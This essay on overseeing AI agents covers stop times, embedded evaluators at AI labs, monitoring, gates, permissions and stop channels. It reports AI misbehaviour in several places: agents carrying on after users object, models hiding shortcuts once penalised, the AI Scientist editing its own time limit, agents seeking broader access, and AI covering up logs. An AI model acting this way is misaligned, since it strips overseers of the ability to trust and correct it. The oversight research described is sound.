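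The researchers then built a display that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people judged finished answers with both the new display and the old one. Correctly spotting an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But participants judged about as many answers correctly with the new display as with the old (77 percent and 73 percent), and when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

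The false confidence may have arisen because the green tick beside each requirement came from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The biologist's plot is safer because he compares it with his own knowledge of how flies walk. The study had only 12 participants, too few to settle how well such displays work, but its results suggest testing them on wrong answers before relying on them.

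### The time it takes to stop an agent

None of these studies measured how long people take to notice a problem in a running agent and stop it. Most experiments removed time pressure, either by making the agent wait for an answer or by having people judge finished work. These experiments therefore isolate attention and judgement well, but they leave out the delay that made Summer Yue run to her computer.

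Incident reports suggest that the delay matters. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents by how the interaction between person and agent broke down. In one group of 60 cases, people had evidence of a problem but not enough time to prevent its immediate effect. In 54 of them, the person regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Another group consists of 42 failed interventions, and in 25 of them the agent received the user's objection and carried on or went further.

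Frequent stops give a person more chances to act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But human supervision seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Anthropic estimated that, for agents other companies build on its models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not.

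Researchers could measure how long it takes to stop a failing agent by planting a harmless failure in a long run and timing from when its first sign appears on the screen. They would separately record when the user looks at it, when she decides to act and when the agent stops. If most of the time passes before she looks, she needs a better alert. If it passes while she works out what the agent is doing, she needs a clearer account of the task. If the agent keeps going after she presses the stop button, the fault is in the harness.

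## What observation achieves after the event

When nobody can stop a failure, someone may still be able to get people or property out of its way. Earthquake early warning is an example. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave at about 6 kilometres a second and a slower, more destructive one at about 3.5. Instruments near the source detect the first wave and send an alert ahead of the second. Japan's high-speed railways use such alerts to brake their trains automatically.

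An earthquake alert gives trains farther from the source more time to brake. The destructive wave takes about 29 seconds to travel 100 kilometres. If detecting the earthquake and sending the alert takes five seconds, a train at that distance has 24 seconds to brake, while one 20 kilometres from the source has less than a second. A train travelling at 270 kilometres an hour that loses 3 kilometres an hour each second would slow to about 200 in those 24 seconds, leaving it with a little over half its original kinetic energy when the shaking starts.

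No bullet train carrying passengers derailed in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. In 2004, a bullet train close to the source of the Niigata earthquake derailed at about 200 kilometres an hour, although nobody on board died. Two cases are too few to show how much the warnings helped, especially since the railway had also strengthened its viaducts before 2011.

A railway can stop its trains when an earthquake begins, even though it can't stop the earthquake. Someone monitoring an AI agent may similarly be able to limit the harm from an action she couldn't prevent. If the agent publishes a password, she can't recall the message, but she can cancel the password before anyone uses it. If it sends customers the wrong price, she can warn them before they pay.

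Precautions like these often involve a smaller loss than stopping the system, so weaker evidence can justify them. The operator in the earlier example needed a 10 percent chance of harm to justify a stop that meant a loss of 10. A precaution that meant a loss of 1 and prevented half of the 100 in damage would be worth taking at 2 percent. But someone has to prepare the precaution in advance. The trains brake in time because engineers connected the alert to the brakes years before the earthquake.

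### From records to repairs

A flight recorder helps investigators find faults that other aircraft share, although it cannot save the flight it records. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and US investigators could not determine the cause. The recorder had stored only a few measurements, which did not include the rudder's position. In September 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. A third rolled without warning in 1996 but landed safely, so investigators had the pilots' account as well as the recording.

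The investigators concluded in 1999 that a valve could jam and drive the rudder the wrong way. In 2002 the US aviation regulator ordered a redesigned rudder control system for the 737 fleet. A more detailed recording of the first crash would have been useless to its crew. It might have helped engineers make that repair before the second crash, though nobody can be sure.

Airlines also analyse recordings of ordinary flights. Software searches for events such as an approach that is too fast, and analysts look for patterns, such as a runway where many crews arrive too high. The airline can then change its training or ask for a different approach procedure before anyone crashes. If risky approaches later become less common, it is difficult to measure how much the analysis contributed, because an airline usually introduces it across its whole fleet, alongside other safety measures.

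A trial with road vehicles measured the effect better. Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reported in 2017 on recorders in 315 vehicles at two companies. In one period, a light in the cab came on when a driver made a harsh manoeuvre, but risky driving did not fall significantly more than in a control group. In another period, supervisors also watched the recordings with the drivers and coached them, and the odds of risky driving fell by about half relative to the control group. The trial counted risky manoeuvres, not crashes, so it can't show how many injuries the coaching prevented. But it suggests that recordings help much more when somebody has the job of acting on them.

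The earlier calculation, in which a repair halved the failure rate, assumed that the engineers had accurate records. Unlike an aircraft, which can't edit its flight recorder, an AI agent may be able to alter or delete its own logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect the tools that record their agents' actions as carefully as other security-critical software.

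Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a company's monitoring tools without having any power over its AI agents. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Such tests can reveal a gap before an agent exploits it, but they help only if the company fixes what the testers find.

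### Assessors inside AI companies

When a company keeps its records private, it alone decides what counts as a problem. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" to the company and publish its findings. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

Dmytro Sizov describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026). The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction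 is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

As written, these terms are much stronger than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that under the reviewers' older agreement, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

A company can remove much of the evidence for a report's conclusions without changing the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a wider right than the one it had announced in October. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could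 still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

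METR couldn't order Anthropic to do anything about this, but the report let other people put pressure on the company and gave lawmakers something specific to ask for. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the United States, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

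Outside review can also correct a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

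OpenAI's programme gives outsiders less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to redact confidential information. A delay can give a company time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it, but it also leaves everyone else uninformed for longer.

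Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' written reasoning, records of earlier training and test runs, and some of the company's unpublished tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment.

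The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal models. This is a significant gap, because a model can cause harm inside a company before its release, and the public has no other way to examine it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is more likely than a member of the public to get OpenAI to act, so in this case a private report may achieve more than a published one.

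Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, negotiated a similar right. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models, during training, testing and internal use, try to undermine attempts to align or control them.

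Within three weeks of that announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo couldn't force OpenAI to provide more access, but it could stop the public from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one. Other safety researchers had already complained that the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

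Some critics think that even generous access achieves little. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is correct, and it makes the comparison with bank examiners misleading, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR's work may still be useful. METR published a disagreement about Anthropic's threshold that the company might have preferred to avoid, and ending the arrangement now would attract attention.

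The objection about independence is harder to answer when readers can't see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so outsiders have to use judgement to assess a company's claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants the evidence to be public so that other people can test that judgement. If the evidence is heavily redacted, the public still has to rely on trust, though trusting METR instead of Anthropic is an improvement if METR is more impartial.

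### When being recorded changes nothing

A record might also prevent harm by making people behave better, since they know that someone may look at it. Police body cameras provide a good test of this. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported in 2019 on a trial in which the Washington, DC police department randomly assigned cameras to about half of 2,224 officers. Officers with cameras used force and received complaints from the public about as often as officers without them, and the differences were not statistically significant.

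An earlier trial in Rialto, California, had raised hopes of a much larger effect. Officers there used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them. But Rialto had only 54 frontline officers. The Washington trial was about forty times as large, so its result deserves more weight.

The Washington result doesn't rule out that recording can change behaviour. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved better, hiding some of the effect. Officers may also have expected that nobody would watch most of the footage. If so, the result fits the theory that observation matters only when it has consequences. Footage may still help settle a complaint, even if the camera didn't prevent the incident. An organisation that installs recorders mainly to deter misconduct should therefore measure whether misconduct falls.

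AI models present a different difficulty, because they may react to observation in ways that make the record less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model does what its developers intend) in 96 percent of cases. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one.

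This could remove much of the evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. By the rule of thumb introduced earlier, the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour is about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The highest plausible rate in that situation is about 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to narrow that range.

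This calculation is close to a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without changing what it does. It may also suspect a test during ordinary use, which would make the tests more like ordinary use than the calculation assumes. Constant suspicion might even deter misbehaviour, until the model finds a reliable sign that nobody is watching. On the other hand, a model may suspect a test without writing so, in which case some of the 40 apparently unsuspecting runs would be misclassified. A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't show whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test, so developers need to compare how the same model behaves with and without signs of one.

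### Keeping a monitor out of training

A company that finds misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning can train the model to stop writing about it, but there is a good case for leaving the reasoning alone. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

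Training makes a model more likely to do whatever raises its score. A model that loses points for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the shortcut still helps it pass the task, the model scores higher by using it without mentioning it than by giving it up, so it learns to hide the shortcut even though nobody intended that.

Google's result comes from an accident in one training run, but researchers had already found the same problem in a deliberate experiment. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

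If developers don't train a model on what a monitor finds, the model is less likely to learn to hide things from the monitor, which therefore remains a more reliable check on whether other training has worked. Leaving the model's reasoning alone also keeps it informative for later decisions, such as whether to release the model. Developers can still use what they read to fix the task, for example by closing the loophole that allowed a shortcut.

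Developers who keep a monitor's findings out of training, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its misbehaviour, can't train directly against some of the misbehaviour they know about. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts. A monitor that reads its reasoning finds 90 of them, and checks on the finished work find 60 of those 90. If the developers penalise only what the checks find, 30 known shortcuts go unpenalised, and some of that behaviour may remain in the released model. They can write better checks, but this takes time and may not be possible for every task. Holding back is worthwhile only if keeping the monitor reliable matters more than the improvement they give up, and that is hard to judge before they know what the model would otherwise hide.

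Developers can also make a monitor less reliable without using it to penalize the model in training. If they train ten versions of a model, read the reasoning of each, and release the one with the fewest visible shortcuts, they may have chosen the best-behaved version or the one that hides the most. The risk grows with every round of selection, so a company that wants a reliable monitor has to keep its results out of training and limit how often it uses them to choose between models.

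## Oversight designs for AI agents

An organisation can check an AI agent's action before the agent takes it, stop the agent partway through a job, or review the work afterwards. Which of these it needs depends mainly on how soon an action could cause harm and how fully and easily someone can undo it. Both can differ widely between actions by the same agent, so it makes sense to choose a design for each kind of action instead of one for the whole agent.

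### Choosing by time to harm and reversibility

If someone can undo an action fully and easily, the agent can go ahead, and a person can review the result while the action can still be undone. If undoing it would leave some damage, the organisation has to compare how soon the harm would occur with how long it takes to intervene. A person with a stop button is enough if she can reliably act in time. If she is too slow but software isn't, the agent needs an automatic pause, which halts it when a measurement crosses a limit. If the action does its damage immediately, only a gate that holds the action for approval can prevent the damage.

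The table applies this reasoning to four actions. The times are invented, and an organisation would have to work out its own. A production database is the live database a business runs on.

| Agent's action | Example time to harm | Can someone undo it? | Main design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | One day, until a colleague sends it out | Yes, by editing or discarding the draft | Post-hoc review |
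| Deleting files with a backup | Eight hours, until staff need the files in the morning | Mostly, but edits made since the last backup are lost | Human stop, then restoring the files |
| Changing a production database | 20 seconds, until customers start ordering at wrong prices | Partly, because restoring the prices doesn't cancel the orders | Automatic pause |
| Sending a payment | None, once the bank accepts the transfer | Rarely | Gate |

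The automatic pause works best if the agent changes the database in small batches. Software can then compare the first hundred new prices with the old ones and halt the agent if the average has collapsed. The pause can't help if a single command erases every price, so commands like that need a gate as well.

Small changes to the arrangements can move an action to a different row. The owner's agent was also deleting files, but she had no backup, so she needed a gate. If a company holds each payment for a day, a person has time to cancel a wrong one, and a human stop may be enough.

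In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and researchers, also uses reversibility to decide how much control an agent needs. The other two factors are the stakes and the agent's "affordances", such as whether it remembers earlier sessions and chooses its own tools. The organisation proposes automated systems that watch an agent as it works and either halt it or alert a person.

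Requiring approval takes a person's attention every time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. For $20 payments, approval saves about one cent per payment on average, which is less than a few seconds of the reviewer's time is worth. For $20,000 payments, it saves an average of $12 each.

Partnership on AI classes deleting data as irreversible. That is a sensible default, but a backup that someone has actually tested changes the answer.

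The organisation also recommends several layers of control, since no single layer catches everything. Layers help less when they miss the same things, as the human testers and the automated check tended to do in Anthropic's experiment.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide how quickly they can expect a person to act. A safety analysis that counts on an operator's action to prevent an accident is said to take "credit" for that action, and regulators limit how much credit an analysis can take for fast action.

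In its guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. Operators should be able to start a safety system themselves but not to cancel a correct automatic action. The guide also quotes an international example that allows at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

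The 30-minute figure in the nuclear rule is a cautious design assumption, not a measurement of how fast operators are. ONR accepts that simpler facilities might justify a different figure. European regulators require plants to justify any action that operators must take within the first 30 minutes, write clear procedures for it, and have staff practise it regularly in a full simulator. A person may well be able to stop an AI agent in two minutes, but under the nuclear rule, anyone relying on that speed would have to show that it is achievable.

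The measured response time also depends on when the clock starts. ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication that something is wrong, while the European rule counts from the event. If an agent starts corrupting a database at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:25, a person who needs ten minutes to respond looks fast by ONR's method, but by the European rule the response takes 35 minutes.

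ANSI/ANS-58.8 is the main American standard on time limits for manual actions at nuclear power plants. Its current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document these limits. The society reaffirmed it in October 2024. The previous edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specified time requirements that a plant had to meet before its safety analysis could rely on an operator to act.

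An earlier edition of the standard let operators perform a safety action only if a single error could not take the plant beyond its design limits. Many approval prompts for AI agents would fail that test, because one careless click can approve a command that erases a database. A second approver would help, provided she reads the command instead of relying on the first approver.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some plants were relying too readily on their operators. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a new procedure at the Salem plant in New Jersey for switching the emergency cooling to another water source. The procedure allowed operators 11.3 minutes after a small coolant leak. The plant had tested crews on a simulator, but the simulator couldn't reproduce the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close by itself and the crew must take extra steps.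 The NRC decided that the plant lacked adequate evidence that its operators would be fast enough.

Regulators also prefer automatic action because they expect it to be more reliable. NRC's *Item B-17* assumed for a 1982 analysis that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands and trained operators under high stress about once in 100. These figures were rough, and the NRC eventually closed the issue without requiring more automation, partly because operator training and procedures had improved. No automated check on AI agents comes near one failure in 10,000, so an organisation can't assume that automating a safeguard will make it as dependable as a reactor's.

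### Trading halts and fighter jets

Stock markets use both gates and automatic pauses. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange. The Commission found that Knight Capital broke this rule when its router sent millions of unwanted orders.

Circuit breakers automatically pause trading across the whole US stock market. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The first limit halted trading four times in March 2020. The pauses give people time to think, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

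A badly chosen limit can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, probably in part because traders hurried to sell after the first pause, before the second limit could stop them. Regulators then dropped the rule. An AI agent might also respond to an approaching limit, such as by rushing the rest of its task, so an organisation should test how its agents behave near one.

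Fighter jets have a much faster safeguard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts an aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

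In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the dive and repeatedly told him over the radio to recover. The student couldn't respond, but software on his aircraft pulled it out of the dive. The instructor was an advisory monitor. He noticed the problem in time, but his advice was useless because the only person who could act on it was unconscious.

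Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The company helped develop the system, but the count is fairly convincing, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such deaths, but this projection is harder to check.

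The system also has to avoid unnecessary takeovers, because one during combat could be dangerous. According to Air Combat Command, one of its design rules is to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The pilot can also override it. Because the software reacts almost instantly, it can wait until a crash is nearly certain. A slower safeguard would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence. Speed can therefore reduce false stops as well as late ones, which eases the dilemma Dekker and Woods found among air traffic controllers, who had to choose between intervening too broadly and too late.

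Intervening only at the last second works well for aircraft because software can calculate from speed, height and terrain whether a crash is coming. Harm from an AI agent is much harder to predict. Deleting 500 files could be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted, and waiting won't show which it is.

### Gates

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code gates the agent's actions without asking a person about every step. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files freely and edit those in the user's project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo an edit. A second AI model checks most other actions before they run.

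That model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement. In tests, this step wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, so the model then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The second step cut false stops to 0.4 percent but raised the share of real overreaching actions that the gate missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

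In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. More knowledge of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this kind of error, because the gate has to work out what the user meant.

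The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't talk the checking model into approving a command. But the checking model then sometimes lacks facts that would help it decide, such as where the agent got the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

Anthropic says that in one case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the gate blocked it. The example shows that a gate can prevent a serious leak, but not how often it does, because Anthropic chose which successes to report. In a tougher test, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The gate missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

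### Narrow permissions

An organisation can also give an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises customer complaints needs to read them, but not to delete them or email the customers. Unlike a gate, this protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action.

In one of Anthropic's own cases, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The gate detected the mismatch. If Claude had been working from an account that couldn't grant that role, there would have been no need to detect it.

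Permissions fail when they are broader than they look. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything the user could, so Anthropic's gate ignores such rules. An agent may also find a way around a narrow permission. In another case from Anthropic's records, an agent that got a login error started searching the computer's settings for other access keys.

Limits on an agent's permissions still allow some harm even when they work as intended. An agent that can change only prices can still set all of them to zero. If the limits are so tight that the agent keeps failing at its job, people will be tempted to remove them, just as users who tire of approval prompts turn them off.

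### Delays and undo

Delaying an agent's actions gives people more time to prevent harm without requiring them to react faster. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending gives the user a chance to catch a message to the wrong person. A company can similarly delay an agent's payments, or move files the agent deletes into a folder that empties after 30 days.

A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending actions before it ends. If a company holds 200 payments overnight and releases them at 9:00, but the person who should check them starts work at 9:30, its suppliers are paid later for no benefit. Some tasks also can't wait. An agent that blocks intruders from a network would be useless with a one-hour delay, so it needs to use actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer instead of erasing it.

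Undoing an action often depends on a backup, which may be older than people think or may never have worked. The agent may also have access to the backup. If the same password opens both the database and its backups, one mistaken clean-up can delete both. The backup should therefore be stored under an account that the agent can't use, and someone should occasionally test that it can be restored.

### A stop channel outside the agent

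A stop channel is the means by which a person's order to halt reaches an AI system. If the order is sent through the agent's own conversation, as Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw were, the agent can miss it or continue despite it.

A limit that the agent can edit has the same weakness. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. Its users could set a maximum time for each experiment. When experiments ran over the limit in testing, the system tried to change the code to give itself more time instead of making the experiments faster. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for built-in limits that the system itself can't override, where appropriate.

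A better stop channel is a separate program, running under a separate account, that can suspend the agent's processes, cancel its access keys and cut its network connection. The person monitoring the agent should be able to use it from her phone, since she may be away from her desk when the alarm sounds.

A stop channel can still fail. Some access keys keep working until they expire, perhaps an hour after someone cancels the account behind them. Jobs the agent has already sent to other computers may continue. If the stop channel uses the same login service as the agent, one outage can disable the channel while the agent is still running. An organisation can find these faults only by triggering a stop and checking whether everything stops.

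### Who answers the alarm

A stop channel also needs someone to use it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access, inspect its records and challenge its results, and that they give those people time for the work rather than adding it to a full workload. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams that have to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart shows seniority but doesn't show who will be available to respond at night.

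Staffing one oversight post for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company that can't afford this should either restrict its agents' riskier actions to working hours or use automatic pauses at night.

In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. Their account doesn't establish whether the delay came from noticing the exposure or from ending it, and the remedy would depend on which it was.

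The responder must keep her authority to stop an AI agent even after she stops one unnecessarily. If she has to defend every false stop to an annoyed manager, she will start waiting until she is certain, and by then it may be too late. An organisation could agree in advance on how many false stops it will accept, so that a single one doesn't count as her failure.

### When stopping does harm

Even a low rate of false stops adds up over a long job. If a gate wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, and the errors are independent, about a third of jobs with 100 checked actions will have at least one false stop. If every false stop ended the job, people would soon turn the gate off.

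Anthropic's gate for Claude Code refuses an individual action without ending the session, so Claude can look for a safer way to continue. A mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to approve actions by hand. If no user is present, it shuts down.

Retries also give the agent more chances to get a harmful action through. If the gate missed 17 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since similar attempts tend to get the same result and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a refusal. Still, a gate that allows retries should become stricter after each refusal of the same kind of action.

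Stopping a task partway through can cause damage that finishing it would not. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 employees and someone stops it after 400. If a colleague then restarts the job from the beginning, 400 people get paid twice. Engineers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects duplicates. For databases, they can group changes so that either all take effect or none do.

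Some tasks can't be stopped safely partway through. An agent halfway through restoring a backup should probably finish, and a fighter jet's collision-avoidance system flies the aircraft to a safe height rather than stopping it. The designer has to define the safe state for each task in advance, because a person with a few seconds to react can't work it out.

Stopping one part of a system can also disrupt the parts that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, automatic pauses halted trading in individual US shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to value funds while some of the shares in them weren't trading. Agents that depend on each other's results could have similar trouble if one of them stops without telling the rest. An agent can also do harm by stopping other people's work. At Anthropic, the gate blocked Claude from ending processes on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster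 and from making deletions that would have shut down other people's training runs.

### Drills with planted failures

An organisation can also use planted failures, such as the decoy files suggested earlier for research, to test whether its own oversight works. Airports already test screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners report them. A company could similarly have an agent send a fake customer record to an outside address that the company controls.

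Three measurements are especially useful:

- The *detection rate* is the share of planted failures that the monitor reports.
- The *time to effective stop* runs from the first visible sign to the agent's last action, which may come well after someone presses the button.
- The *harm after the alarm* is the damage done between the alarm and the effective stop.

The last measurement shows where improvements would help most. Suppose an agent deletes five decoy files a second, the alarm sounds after 10 seconds, and the agent stops a minute later. It deletes 50 files before the alarm and 300 after it. Sounding the alarm in half the time would save 25 files, while halving the response time would save 150.

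The organisation should compare the time to harm with its slowest response times, because an average can hide slow responses. If harm takes ten minutes, and responders usually stop the agent in four but take fifteen in one drill out of ten, the average is well under ten minutes, but responders would still be too late in about a tenth of failures.

A few drills give only a rough estimate of how often a monitor detects failures. If she detects 16 of 20 planted failures, her measured rate is 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Frequent drills give a better estimate, but they also affect her performance, because people look harder for things they often find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.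 A monitor who meets a planted failure every day may therefore do better in drills than she would with a real failure once a year. This is a good reason to continue the drills, but her measured rate may not hold if they stop.

The drills also have to include the hard cases, which the simulator at Salem left out. In some drills, the stop button should fail, the usual responder should be away, or the agent should be in the middle of a task that is dangerous to interrupt.

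### Blame without power

In a 2016 working paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

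In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the last safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

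Uber's safety driver had a working brake and was not watching the road, so some of the blame seems fair. But Uber had chosen a design that depended on someone staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which research on vigilance suggests many people can't do. The case for blaming someone who monitors an AI agent is weaker still if that person can't stop it.

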